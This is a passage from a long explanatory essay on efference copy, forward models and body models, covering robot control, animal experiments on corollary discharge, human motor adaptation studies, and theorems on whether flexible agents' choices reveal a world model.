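The short formula works only if the motor does what the controller orders. Suppose the motor can move the gripper by at most 2 cm per step. If the estimate and reading are both 10 and the controller orders −5, the gripper moves to 8, but the short formula gives an estimate of 5. The long version correctly gives 8 if it receives the −2 that the motor delivered. Johansson shows the effect on a simulated servo motor, which became unstable after large changes of target. The instability disappeared when he gave the observer the motor's actual input. Olsson warns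 in *On Hazards of Using Fundamental Anti-Windup Technique for H2 State-Space Controllers* that this remedy can still leave control badly degraded, or even oscillating indefinitely.

An operator may also override the command. If the gripper is switched to manual and held at 10, the short formula again puts it at 5. In *PID Control with Anti Reset Windup*, Kantor adds a tracking input to a heater's controller to handle the change from manual to automatic control, and finds that it also helps when the controller's command exceeds what the heater can deliver.

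Unreliable networks cause a similar problem. In *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025), commands that arrive too late are discarded, so the agent's own record does not show which ones will take effect. A buffer beside the plant sends the agent a list of upcoming actions. In these cases the controller needs information about which commands reached the plant, because even a complete record of the ones it sent would mislead it.

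Keeping the parts separate also helps when the body changes. If a new gearbox doubles the strength of the gripper's motor, the long version needs a new value for b. The short version needs −0.4 in place of 0.1, but it doesn't contain the information needed to calculate that number. A controller would have to compare its commands with their results to discover the new strength itself, as some robots do to infer the shape of their own bodies.

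The policy may also change. If the designer lowers K from 0.5 to 0.25 to make the gripper move more gently, the number in the short formula has to rise from 0.1 to 0.35. The observer in the long version can stay the same, because it receives the command itself and works whatever rule produced it. An animal's efference copy could have the same advantage. Fast control under delay requires information about recent commands in some form, but the controller doesn't have to represent the rule behind them. An observer that receives each command has less need for a model of the policy than one that has to infer the commands.

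## Efference copy and forward models in animals

When someone looks from one side of a room to the other, the image of the room sweeps across the retina, much as it would if the eyes stayed still and the room moved. The receptors' signals alone therefore do not show what caused the motion. Biologists call sensory input *reafference* if the animal's own movement caused it and *exafference* if anything else did. An animal that confused the two might flee from the air that its own walking stirs up, or undo every turn as soon as it made one.

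Crapse and Sommer write in *Corollary discharge across the animal kingdom* that surviving species seem to have overcome this problem with a "remarkably uniform mechanism", in which the nervous system keeps track of its own commands. Experiments can show that a particular animal does this, but that doesn't show that it has to, because another design might control the same body equally well.

### Two experiments from 1950

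Von Holst and Mittelstaedt (1950), in *Das Reafferenzprinzip*, described a fly walking inside a cylinder painted with vertical stripes. When the cylinder rotated, the fly turned with it. This reflex, the *optomotor response*, normally steadies the fly's view by turning it back when, for example, a gust of wind turns it. But when the cylinder was still, the fly could turn freely, even though each turn moved the stripes across its eyes and should have triggered the reflex. Posture raised a similar puzzle. Powers (2022), in *The Reafference Principle and Control Theory*, explains that physiologists then thought reflexes corrected any deviation from a normal posture, which makes it hard to see how an animal could ever adopt a different one.

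Von Holst and Mittelstaedt tested whether the fly stops responding to what it sees while it turns. They rotated the fly's head 180 degrees about its long axis, which swapped left and right in its view. If the fly ignored its vision during a turn, it should still have turned normally, but once it began to turn in either direction, it kept circling. They concluded that the nervous system still uses visual input during a turn but subtracts the expected part. With the head upside down, the image moves opposite to the expected direction, so the subtraction makes the mismatch larger.

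In the passage that Hoffmann (2018) translates, von Holst and Mittelstaedt start from the motor command and ask what the nervous system does with the sensory input that the command causes. Reflex theorists had started from a stimulus and asked what response it produced.

In the same year, the American neuropsychologist Roger Sperry published a similar experiment on swellfish. He rotated one of the fish's eyes by 180 degrees and covered the other with foil, and the fish swam in circles (Fukutomi and Carlson, 2020, *A History of Corollary Discharge*). Sperry then removed different parts of the brain and the balance organs. The circling stopped only when he removed the part of the optic tectum, a visual centre, that received signals from the rotated eye. He proposed that a by-product of the motor command, which he called a *corollary discharge*, combined with signals from the eye there. The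 surgery is weak evidence for that location because it also deprived the fish of the reversed view that made it circle.

Many writers treat "corollary discharge" and "efference copy" as synonyms. Fukutomi and Carlson use "corollary discharge" for any signal from the motor system that influences how the brain processes sensation, and "efference copy" only for a signal that subtracts expected input.

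### From command to correction

Suppose a fly turns left at 100 degrees a second in a cylinder that is not moving. According to von Holst and Mittelstaedt's hypothesis, with the later idea of a *forward model* filled in, the following happens:

1. A higher centre sends the command to turn left to the muscles.
2. A copy of the command goes to the visual system.
3. A forward model converts the copy into a prediction, in this case that the image will move right at 100 degrees a second.
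4. The visual system subtracts the prediction from the motion that the eyes report.
5. The remainder drives the reflex.

The remainder is zero, so the fly keeps turning. If the cylinder also starts to rotate right at 20 degrees a second, the image moves right at 120, the remainder is 20, and the reflex responds only to the cylinder's rotation. In the fly with the rotated head, the image moves left at 100 degrees a second. Subtracting a rightward motion of 100 leaves a leftward motion of 200, so the reflex pushes the fly further in the direction it is already turning.

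The third step requires more than a record of the command to the muscles, because the image motion that results also depends on the body. Jékely, Godfrey-Smith and Keijzer (2021), in *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution*, give the example of a fish that has stopped beating its tail. It keeps gliding, so water still flows past the sensors along its sides, and the nervous system can continue to suppress their signals although it is no longer sending a command to swim. Subtracting the current command would not achieve this. The system has to allow for the body's inertia, which is part of a body model.

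However, the fly's behaviour can be explained without an efference copy or a prediction. Heisenberg and Wolf (1979), in *On the Fine Structure of Yaw Torque in Visual Flight Orientation*, recall that Mittelstaedt himself pointed this out in 1951. The fly might add its own turning drive to the reflex. Suppose the reflex produces 4 degrees a second of turning for every degree a second of image motion. If the brain supplies a leftward drive of 500 degrees a second, the fly can turn left at 100, because the image then moves right at 100 and the reflex contributes 400 to the right. The reflex slows the turn but does not prevent it. If the head is upside down, the reflex assists the turn instead, and the fly speeds up until its legs can go no faster. This scheme therefore explains both the free turning and the circling.

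Heisenberg and Wolf devised a test to distinguish the two explanations. They glued a fruit fly to a device that measured how hard it tried to turn, and fixed its head to its body. The fly still made bursts of turning effort lasting about half a second. Because it could not turn, the experimenters could choose what it saw during a burst. If the fly merely added its drive to the reflex, it should have responded to image motion in either direction. It did not respond to motion in the direction that its turn would normally have caused, but it responded to motion in the opposite direction with a fast, vigorous turning effort. The fly therefore seems to have an efference copy, although the additive explanation shows that a fly could turn without one.

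Later researchers recorded from the cells involved. Kim, Fenk and colleagues (2016), in *Direction-specific silencing of the Drosophila gaze stabilization system*, report that a single identified neuron associated with the optomotor response receives silencing signals during rapid turns. But the copy need not be a detailed prediction. Fischer and Schnell (2022), in *Multiple mechanisms mediate the suppression of motion vision during escape maneuvers*, studied the turns fruit flies make when an object looms towards them, and found that an inhibitory copy suppressed responses to motion during turns in both directions, and only in some of the cells. A signal that has the same effect in left and right turns cannot represent the motion that each turn will cause.

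### A cricket that sings and a fish that discharges

A male cricket sings by rubbing its forewings together. The song exceeds 100 decibels at its source, and the cricket's ears are on its front legs. Without some protection, its hearing would become less sensitive after every song. Fukutomi and Carlson describe a series of experiments in which Poulet and Hedwig worked out how the cricket avoids this.

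They first recorded from auditory neurons in singing crickets and found that these responded less to the cricket's own song than to equally loud sounds heard at rest. To rule out an effect of the sound itself, they removed one forewing, so that the cricket moved the other in silence. The neurons still received inhibitory signals in time with the wing. To rule out signals from sensors in the moving wing, they then cut all the relevant nerves except those from the ears. The wing could no longer move, but the nervous system still produced the rhythm of singing, and the inhibition continued in time with it. The signal must therefore have come from the motor system.

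In *The cellular basis of a corollary discharge*, Poulet and Hedwig then traced the inhibition to a single interneuron, a neuron that connects other neurons. It starts in the part of the nervous system that contains the wing motor neurons. When they activated it in a resting cricket, the auditory neurons responded less to sound. When they silenced it during singing, the inhibition disappeared, but the song did not depend on the interneuron.

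This neuron carries very little information. It fires as the wings close, which is when they make a sound, so it provides a record of the command for a fraction of a second, but it doesn't specify what the song will sound like. A fixed connection is enough because closing the wings always has the same effect.

The neuron also serves only one sense, hearing. Singing also disturbs hairs at the rear of the cricket's abdomen that detect moving air. *Corollary discharge inhibition of wind-sensitive cercal giant interneurons* shows that inhibition in the wind-sensing pathway begins as the wings open, before the hearing neuron fires. Activating the hearing neuron had no effect on the wind-sensitive cell that the experimenters tested. The cricket must therefore have a second corollary discharge for wind, and nothing in these experiments suggests that the two draw on a shared model of the cricket.

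African electric fish need more information than this. They emit brief electric pulses and find prey by sensing the much weaker fields that other animals produce. The receptors for those weak fields also respond to the fish's own pulse, in a complicated pattern that lasts about a tenth of a second. If the brain blocked the receptors' signals for that long after every pulse, the fish would miss its prey.

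Curtis Bell showed that an electric fish's brain learns the pattern of sensory input its own discharge causes and subtracts it. He paralysed the fish with a drug, so that its brain still issued the command to discharge but no pulse followed. He then delivered an artificial pulse with each command. Neurons in the fish's brain responded strongly to the pulse at first, but after several minutes their response had shrunk greatly. When Bell stopped the pulses, the same neurons began to respond to the command alone, and this new response was roughly the original one turned upside down. It faded as the commands continued without pulses.

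The upside-down response is a prediction that the fish had learned, stored and used, so the circuit contains a forward model for one command. That model is also a small body model, because it captures how the electric organ affects the fish's own receptors.

### Where is my hand?

In humans, the standard evidence for a forward model comes from Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan (1995), in *Internal Model for Sensorimotor Integration*. Eight men each performed 300 trials in which they judged the position of their unseen hand. At the start of each trial, a light let the participant see his arm for two seconds. The light then went out, and he moved his hand slowly left or right in a straight line until he heard a tone. Motors pushed the hand along with a force of 3 newtons, resisted it with the same force, or applied no force. After stopping, he used his other hand to move a cursor to where he believed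 his thumb was.

On average, participants thought they had moved further than they had. The error grew during the first second of movement, to a peak of 0.9 cm, and then slowly declined. The variance of the estimates also rose for about a second before levelling off at around 2 square centimetres. The assisting force increased the average error and the resisting force reduced it, but neither affected the variance.

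Wolpert and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a *Kalman filter*, an observer like the one for the gripper, except that its weighting of sensory corrections changes over time. The participant has just seen his arm, so the estimate is accurate at first and the filter relies mainly on a forward model driven by the motor command. If that model slightly exaggerates the effect of force, the error accumulates. As the estimate becomes less certain, the filter gives more weight to *proprioception*, the sense of the body's position from receptors in muscles and joints, and the error shrinks. Wolpert and colleagues report that simpler models based only on the commands or only on proprioception could not reproduce the rise and fall in error.

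The fit is impressive, but Wolpert and colleagues obtained it by making the forward model exaggerate the effect of force, an assumption they chose because people overestimate how far they have moved. The overestimate might also arise without a forward model, from the way people combine visual and proprioceptive estimates of the hand's location in the dark. They made two predictions that could distinguish these explanations. A patient without proprioception should show an error that keeps growing, and someone who had lost the forward model should underestimate the distance.

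If their explanation is right, the human brain contains a model of the arm and uses it, together with a record of motor commands, to estimate the body's state. But the task was to report where the hand was, so the experiment does not show how much worse people would move their hands if they had to rely on the senses alone.

### Why people cannot tickle themselves

Blakemore, Frith and Wolpert (1999), in *Spatio-temporal prediction modulates the perception of self-produced stimuli*, used two robots to study self-produced touch. Participants moved the arm of one robot with their left hand, and the second robot stroked their right palm. In other trials the second robot stroked the palm while the participants stayed still. Participants consistently rated the touch they had produced as less tickly, less intense and less pleasant.

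The robots also let the experimenters delay the touch after the movement. As the delay rose from zero to 200 milliseconds, the ratings of ticklishness increased. The left hand made the same movement at every delay and the right hand received the same touch, so a general dulling of sensation during movement would not explain the difference. The brain seems to predict *when* the touch will occur. *Rapid learning and unlearning of predicted sensory delays in self-generated touch* reports that people can learn to expect a delay and then unlearn it. Their prediction, like the electric fish's, adjusts to experience, even when a machine links the movement to the touch.

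Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith (1998), in *Central cancellation of self-produced tickle sensation*, looked for the source of the prediction in the brain. Six people lay in a scanner with the left palm close to a piece of foam on a rod, which they could move with the right hand. In the four conditions, they moved the foam against the palm, moved the rod with the foam out of the palm's reach, felt the foam while an experimenter moved it, or rested. Comparing all four let the researchers subtract the effects of movement alone and of touch alone.

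Self-produced touch led to less activity than external touch in the secondary somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, and in part of the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. Activity in the somatosensory cortex was equally low whether or not a movement resulted in touch, but activity in the cerebellum was reduced only when it did. The researchers inferred that the cerebellum predicts the specific sensations a movement will cause and supplies the signal that cancels them.

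This inference goes somewhat beyond the data. A scan shows which areas are more or less active, but it can't establish that one sends predictions to another. The participants also knew before each condition whether they would feel anything, so a general expectation of touch may have contributed. The experiment with delays is better evidence of prediction, although it doesn't show where in the brain it occurs.

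It also concerns perception rather than control, since a person who found her own touch ticklish could still pick up a cup. Wolpert and colleagues list several ways a forward model could improve control, such as estimating the result of a movement before slow sensory feedback arrives, or turning a visual error into a correction to the motor command. Researchers now dispute whether people learn in the second way.

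### Does learning from errors go through a forward model?

*A neural implementation model of feedback-based motor learning* describes a standard experiment on this kind of learning. Participants reach for a target while watching a cursor that represents their hand, but the experimenter rotates the cursor's path. Over many trials, participants change the direction of their reach until the cursor goes straight to the target. Part of this change is deliberate, but the rest, called *implicit adaptation*, happens without conscious effort and can continue even when participants try to ignore the cursor.

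In the traditional theory, the brain compares the cursor's path with a forward model's prediction, corrects the model, and then uses it to choose a better command. In 2021 Hadjiosif, Krakauer and Haith argued for a simpler process in which the error changes the policy directly. If the cursor goes too far left, the next reach goes further right, and the brain doesn't need to predict anything about the cursor.

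The two theories make almost the same predictions when the experimenter rotates the cursor's path, so Hadjiosif and colleagues used a mirror reversal. Suppose the target is straight ahead and the hand goes 4 degrees right, so the cursor goes 4 degrees left. If the brain directly shifts the next reach to the right by half the error, the hand goes 6 degrees right and the cursor 6 degrees left. On the following reach, both are off by 9 degrees. A learner with a forward model that had learned the reversal would move the hand left instead, and the error would shrink. Hadjiosif and colleagues found that implicit adaptation made the errors larger. The integral controller on the robot's elbow failed in the same way when someone wired its motor backwards, because it too relied on a fixed assumption about which direction reduces the error.

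Growing errors do not rule out every forward model, though, because a crude one could also produce them. Suppose the brain assumes that the cursor always differs from the hand by some constant angle. When the hand goes 4 degrees right and the cursor 4 degrees left, the brain infers an offset of 8 degrees to the left. It compensates by sending the hand 8 degrees right, and the cursor goes 8 degrees left. Hadjiosif and colleagues therefore also examined how adaptation changed over time and from target to target, and concluded that these patterns fitted direct changes to the policy better than changes to a forward model. They accepted that the brain uses forward models to keep track of the body, which is what Wolpert and colleagues had tested, and disputed only the models' role in planning.

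Szarka, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence for an efferent-based prediction contributing to implicit motor adaptation*, asked people to "reach" by pushing on a handle that did not move. The force moved a cursor along a rotated path that participants were told to ignore. They adapted anyway. Some theories hold that adaptation depends on a conflict between where people see the cursor and where they feel the hand, but here the hand felt as though it was still at its starting point. Szarka and colleagues argue that a prediction based on the motor command also contributes. This is evidence that the brain uses a record of the motor command during adaptation, but it doesn't settle the dispute about planning, because the distance between the cursor and the target could still have changed the policy directly.

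Other researchers have questioned what the "error" is. Tsay, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding implicit sensorimotor adaptation as a process of proprioceptive re-alignment*, propose that adaptation reduces the gap between where people feel their hand is and where they meant it to go. *Perceptual error based on Bayesian cue combination drives implicit motor adaptation* notes that implicit adaptation can exceed the error that caused it and that it stops increasing once the rotation is large. A simple error-correcting process explains neither finding. Both findings count against the simplest versions of the two theories, since both theories assume that people learn more from larger errors.

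Wang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution*, argue that earlier results conflict because implicit adaptation has several components with different goals. If selecting a movement and executing it adapt separately, one could adapt using a forward model and the other without one.

### Zebrafish that correct first and recalibrate later

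A larval zebrafish, like a fly, follows moving scenery, which keeps it from drifting downstream. It swims in bursts of about a third of a second. If an experimenter reduces the visual motion caused by a burst, the fish swims for longer. Earlier researchers had proposed that the fish compares what it sees with a prediction from a forward model, possibly in the cerebellum. Markov, Petrucco and colleagues (2021), in *A cerebellar internal model calibrates a feedback controller involved in sensorimotor control*, tested whether a feedback controller alone could explain this response.

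The experimenters held the fish's head still and showed it a moving pattern of stripes. A camera tracked its tail, and a computer moved the stripes as if the fish were swimming freely. The experimenters then changed the visual effect of swimming from one burst to the next by weakening, strengthening or delaying it, or by removing it for 75 milliseconds at a time.

The fish took about 220 milliseconds to react to any of these changes, so the first part of each burst was the same whatever they saw. This is how a controller that waits for sensory feedback should behave, and Markov and colleagues built one as a computer model. It adds up the visual motion over time and starts a burst when the total reaches a threshold, without predicting what the fish will see. After they adjusted it to match normal swimming, it reproduced the fish's main responses to the altered feedback, including the different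 effects of removing the feedback early or late in a burst.

Even this controller contains a trace of its own commands, because a second component adds up the motor command during a burst and eventually stops the burst. Markov and colleagues liken this component to tiredness and allow that it might represent fatigue in the muscles rather than anything in the brain. If it is in the brain, it is a crude record of commands, but the fish uses it to end a burst, not to predict what it will see.

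In a longer experiment, 100 fish experienced a constant delay of 225 milliseconds between swimming and its visual effect. Their bursts became longer at first but gradually returned towards normal. When the delay ended, the bursts became shorter than they had been at the start. In another group, Markov and colleagues destroyed the Purkinje cells, the main output neurons of the cerebellar cortex. These fish still reacted to sudden changes, and to the delay even more strongly than fish with intact cells. But their bursts did not return towards normal as the delay continued.

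So a fish can correct its swimming without a working cerebellum, but needs one to adjust to a lasting change. Markov and colleagues conclude that the cerebellum holds an internal model that recalibrates the feedback controller. The evidence for recalibration is stronger than the evidence for a model. As in the dispute about human reaching, the cerebellum could learn by adjusting the controller's settings directly, without predicting the visual effect of swimming. The computer model shows that a fish could react without a forward model, but it doesn't rule one out, since a fish that had one might react in the same way.

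### Reafference as the origin of a self

Jékely and colleagues argue that reafference gave animals their first kind of self. They define a *body-self* as an organisation in which an animal's movements affect its senses and its senses guide its movements, so that the animal acts as a single unit. The shape of the body and the position of the sensors are as much a part of this organisation as the nervous system. They think animals needed a body-self early in their evolution, and that animals without nerves, such as sponges, can have a partial one.

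A jellyfish, for example, has organs around the edge of its bell in which a small weight presses on sensory cells when the animal tilts. If swimming tilts the jellyfish, these organs detect the tilt and the animal can right itself. It doesn't have to tell whether its own stroke or a wave caused the tilt, because the correction is the same. This is reafferent sensing without a corollary discharge, and it gives the animal the simplest kind of body-state estimate.

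Some animals may solve the problem of reafference by having sensors in the right place. The larva of the marine worm *Platynereis* swims by beating its cilia, which makes water flow past its body. Some of its flow sensors are at the very front of its head, at a point where the flow it creates is zero. Jékely and colleagues suggest that these sensors respond mainly to currents from outside. If so, the larva separates reafference from exafference without keeping any record of what it is doing.

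According to Jékely and colleagues, an animal with a corollary discharge has a self "in a richer sense", because its nervous system actively marks the difference between self and other. Even this richer self requires little information. The cricket's neuron provides a brief record of a command, and the electric fish's learned prediction adds a small model of its body. Neither gives the animal a policy model. The copy exists only once the nervous system has issued the command, so the cricket cannot use it to predict whether it will sing tomorrow. Information about having designers or overseers is even further from what this account requires, and no animal in these studies needs it.

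*The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness* discusses Jékely and colleagues' account and sets out a separate theory. It links only the more advanced form of reafference to felt sensation, and proposes that the minimum structure is a sensory neuron, a motor neuron and an interneuron that combines their signals. That is a much larger claim about what such a circuit does, but even if it were true, the circuit would represent no more about the animal.

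Researchers have found corollary discharges in insects, worms and vertebrates, but not so far in jellyfish, comb jellies or sponges. Jékely and colleagues say these animals may have such signals that nobody has found yet. Their other explanation is that an animal needs the signals only when it can do many different things. If it always makes the same swimming movement, evolution can build the sensory effects of that movement into the design of its body. If it can also turn its head, grasp food or walk, the same sensation may have several causes, so a signal that specifies the current action becomes useful.

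## What a flexible agent's behaviour reveals about its world model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks built machines that moved around cluttered rooms without maps. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he argued that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and leaves nothing out, so a robot only has to sense the right things often enough.

In his first robot, Allen, the lowest layer of the program treated each sonar echo as a push away from an obstacle, stronger for nearer obstacles, and moved the robot in the direction of the combined push. A second layer chose a random direction about every ten seconds, and a third steered towards distant places. The lower layers could turn the robot aside, so the third layer measured how the robot had actually moved and corrected the heading, without having to keep track of the other layers' commands. Two later robots, Tom and Jerry,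 were toy cars with four one-bit sensors each, and their whole program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates. They could follow a moving object without hitting it, because one layer drove them towards it and another stopped them when they got too close.

But Allen could not take on a goal such as visiting the window twice and then waiting by the door. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that can pursue many different goals, including goals with several steps, always has a recoverable model, meaning one that an observer could compute from its choices.

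### Depth and failure rate

The theorem concerns a world with a finite number of states and at least two actions. In each state, each action has a fixed probability, called a *transition probability*, of leading to each possible next state. The agent can see which state the world is in and can get from any state to any other, though perhaps not directly. A world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities, with a limit on their error.

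The simplest goal is to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action in that state, either now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these, and its *depth*, n, is the number of sub-goals in the sequence. "Go to the kitchen, then to the living room, then to the charger" has a depth of 3. A goal can also include alternative sequences, and its depth is then the length of the longest one.

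The *failure rate*, δ, is a form of regret. It is the largest fraction by which the agent's chance of success may fall below the best possible chance. If the best policy would achieve a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time. Richens and colleagues assume that this bound holds for every goal up to depth n. Their only assumption about the agent's inner workings or training is that it always makes the same choice given the same history and goal.

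### Reading a probability from a first step

Suppose that when a robot closes its gripper on a cup, it picks the cup up 70% of the time. An observer wants to find this number without watching any grasps. She gives the robot a goal with two alternatives. It can step left and then succeed on *at most* k of five attempts, or step right and then succeed on *more than* k of five. The robot cannot grasp badly on purpose, because both alternatives prescribe the same action for every attempt. Its only decision is the first step, and the better choice depends on k.

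| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Better first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 99.8% | right |
| 1 | 3% | 97% | right |
| 2 | 16% | 84% | right |
| 3 | 47% | 53% | right |
| 4 | 83% | 17% | left |
| 5 | 100% | 0% | left |

A perfect robot switches from right to left at k = 4. Richens and colleagues estimate the probability of success by subtracting a half from this k and dividing by the number of attempts, which gives 3.5/5 = 0.7. The estimate matches the true value exactly only by luck, since a robot with any success rate between about 69% and 87% would switch at the same k. An imperfect robot makes the estimate even less precise. If δ is 0.2, the robot may also step left at k = 3, because the 47% chance of success on the left is more than four-fifths of the 53% chance on the right. The estimate would then be 0.5.

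More attempts give a sharper answer. Each attempt adds two sub-goals, one for closing the gripper on the cup and one for the result, and the first step adds one more, so N attempts make a goal of depth 2N + 1. If p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 at depth 101 (50 attempts) and 0.0075 at depth 10,001. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 reveals p to within 0.022 at depth 10,001. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If the gripper jams once in a thousand attempts, the bound at depth 101 with δ = 0.1 is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself, so the agent could treat jams as impossible.

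The observer can reconstruct all the transition probabilities by asking such questions about every state, action and outcome. This avoids the triviality that troubled Thobani, whose golfer could hold the putter at one angle forever. Here, no fixed first step suits both k = 2 and k = 4.

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have proved only that the policy encodes the information in a world model, not that the agent plans with it. They still conclude that there is no "model-free" route to general agents, meaning that training an agent to be this flexible is at least as hard as learning how its world works. This conclusion follows if it is read as a claim about what information the policy must contain, but an engineer could still build the agent without any component that makes predictions.

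One could also object that the result depends heavily on the choice of goals. Asking an agent to choose between "at most three successes" and "more than three" is almost asking it for a probability, so it is unsurprising that good choices reveal that probability. The proof needs only a small family of such goals, and Richens and colleagues expect that many other sets of tasks would work as well. These may include ordinary errands, but the theorem does not show that they do.

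### A test in a small world

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure, in which the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. The robot with the 70% grasp should prefer three successes in a row (a 34% chance) to a single failure (30%), but it should prefer the single failure to four successes in a row (24%). If the robot always chooses the likelier outcome, these two choices place its success rate between 68% and 72%.

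The test world had 20 states and 5 actions, with randomly generated transition probabilities and at most five possible outcomes for each action in each state. The agents learned about it by moving at random for between 500 and 10,000 steps, with ten agents for each amount of training. With goals of depth 50, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. For the most experienced agents, the error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.032 at depth 100, but barely fell further, to 0.031, at depth 600.

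The remaining error was roughly as large as the agents' limited experience would produce. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times on average, and an estimate of a 20% chance from 100 trials is typically off by three or four percentage points. The procedure therefore seems to have recovered the agents' own beliefs, including their mistakes. Richens and colleagues show that one should expect this of an agent that acts nearly optimally by the standard of its own model.

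Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition on the failure rate. The procedure still worked, which suggests that low average regret may be enough. However, Richens and colleagues had built each agent to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The procedure had no access to that model and used only the agent's choices. The experiment therefore shows that choices can reveal an existing model, but it does not test whether an agent built without one would acquire it.

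### Agents that look one step ahead

The bound above is useless at depth 1. To find out whether this was a weakness of their proof, Richens and colleagues considered an agent that is optimal for every goal of the form "be in one of these states at the next step" but need not be competent at longer ones. They proved that its behaviour places no limit on any transition probability.

Suppose the agent has to open a door, and it pushes. An observer can infer that pushing works at least as well as pulling, but not whether pushing works 99% of the time or 1% of the time, because the agent could choose to push in either case if pulling worked equally often. The general proof uses a world in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so the agent's choices cannot rule out any probabilities.

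Many of the controllers discussed so far resemble this agent more than the general one. A thermostat or an integrator on a robot's elbow pursues one kind of goal and corrects errors as they appear. The theorem gives no reason to expect either to have a world model.

### Randomness, hidden states and uneven skill

Three papers from 2026 examine what happens when the assumptions are relaxed. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, allows the agent to choose at random, which lets it hedge. An agent that tosses a fair coin for its first step and then does its best succeeds half the time at any of the either-or goals. This is at least half of the best possible rate, although the first step reveals nothing. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below 1/2. His bound is also looser, at about 0.12 instead of 0.075 for p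 = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 50 attempts.

He also proves that the simpler goals from the experiment, with one run set against another, are enough to recover the probabilities from a non-random agent whose failure rate is below 1/2. The agent therefore needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem assumes.

Cifuentes's extension to partly hidden worlds is more surprising, because it holds even if the agent cannot tell any two states apart. This is possible because the goals still refer to the true states and set no time limit. The agent only has to choose the right first step, which depends on p. After that, it can move at random and will eventually make the required attempts. Cifuentes points out that such an agent can achieve a goal without knowing it has done so. He suspects that a penalty for slowness might make the result false. If the goals referred to observations instead,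 an agent whose observations were always the same could be optimal without any information about the underlying world.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question whether any realistic agent has one failure rate for all goals. They consider agents that choose actions using only the current state and the goal. They prove that unless such an agent is perfect, for any failure rate below 1 there is a goal, perhaps a very deep one, at which the agent does worse. This does not refute the original theorem, which sets a maximum depth. But it means that an observer cannot keep learning more from such an agent by testing it on deeper goals and assuming that the failure rate stays the same.

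Lu and colleagues propose examining one transition at a time. Success at an online purchase, for instance, may depend on logging in correctly and hardly at all on the rest of the website. If the agent does well on goals that isolate a transition, its choices reveal that transition's probability to within an error bound. Part of this bound does not shrink with depth. For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, that part is about 0.03. They prove that, for other transitions, a model built from the agent's behaviour must differ from the real world by a non-trivial amount. Their procedure takes the true probability as given and checks whether the agent's choices fit it, so it is better suited to auditing an agent in a known environment than to exploring an unknown one.

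### Bets and memory

The third paper, *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026), reveals the most about the inside of an agent. It replaces the limit on every goal with a limit on average regret, so an agent may fail badly at some goals. It also lets the agent act at random and reduces each test to a bet between two outcomes.

Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening. The *margin*, m, is the distance from even odds, here 0.4. An agent that always bets on the event wins 90% of the time, and one that always bets against it wins 10% of the time. If the agent makes the wrong bet in a proportion w of cases, it wins 0.9 − 0.8w of the time, so its regret is 0.8w/0.9. In general,

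regret = w × 4m/(1 + 2m).

A regret of 0.05 at this margin means w is 0.05 × 0.9/0.8, about 5.6%. If the margin is larger, the same regret allows even fewer wrong bets. At a margin of only 0.05, it allows 27.5%, because a wrong bet on a nearly even chance adds little regret.

In a fully visible world, this is enough to recover the transition probabilities approximately, on average. In a partly hidden one, Nayebi lets the agent bet on its own future observations, so that it can tell whether it has achieved its goals. The agent might bet, for example, on whether a camera will show the cup in the gripper after a certain series of commands. The right bet is the same whether the chance is 60% or 90%, so an observer cannot learn the exact probability from these bets alone. To estimate it, the observer has to offer the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known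 odds, and vary those odds, much as with the bets on the cup in Wentworth's argument. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most 5 percentage points.

Such a bet can concern the next observation, so an agent's choices can reveal a probability without a long horizon. The one-step agent at the door revealed nothing because it only compared one unknown chance with another. Lotteries provide a known standard for comparison, as do the repeated attempts in the deeper goals.

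Nayebi's theorem on memory follows from the same inequality. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but an event has a 90% chance after the first and a 10% chance after the second. If both histories leave the agent's memory in the same state, the agent must make the same bet, or the same mixture of bets, after each. Whatever it does, it will win half the time on average, when it could have won 90% of the time. Its average regret is therefore 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. An agent with low regret on such pairs must usually have different memory states after the two histories. If its average regret is 0.05, its memory can merge two histories with these opposite odds in at most about 11% of cases.

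### What the recovered model covers

Using Richens and colleagues' method, an observer can recover a model of the probable results of each action the agent could take in a given state. If the state includes the angles of a robot's joints, the model covers the robot's body. For example, it might include an 80% probability that half power at the elbow moves the forearm from 70 to 75 degrees. A sufficiently flexible robot therefore has a recoverable body model, in the same sense and for the same reason that it has a recoverable model of the cups on its table.

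As with the elbow's integrator, facts about the body and facts about the environment can be hard to separate. The chance that a command lifts a crate depends on both the motor and the crate, and the theorem gives only the combined probability. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) holds the agent's body fixed for simplicity, so facts about it become part of the environment's rules. He adds that an agent that has to work with several bodies would need an extra variable for the body, and its policy would also depend on that variable.

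The recovered model takes the agent's action as an input, so it does not predict which action the agent will choose. An observer can discover the agent's choices by giving it goals, but those choices are the agent's policy, which is not part of the model. An agent prone to mistakes in one of two alternatives could gain by foreseeing them. But the theorem assumes a limited failure rate on each alternative taken separately, as well as on the choice between them. If that rate is low, the agent can choose its first step well enough from the odds set by the world, without a model of its own policy, even when the goal has a hundred steps.

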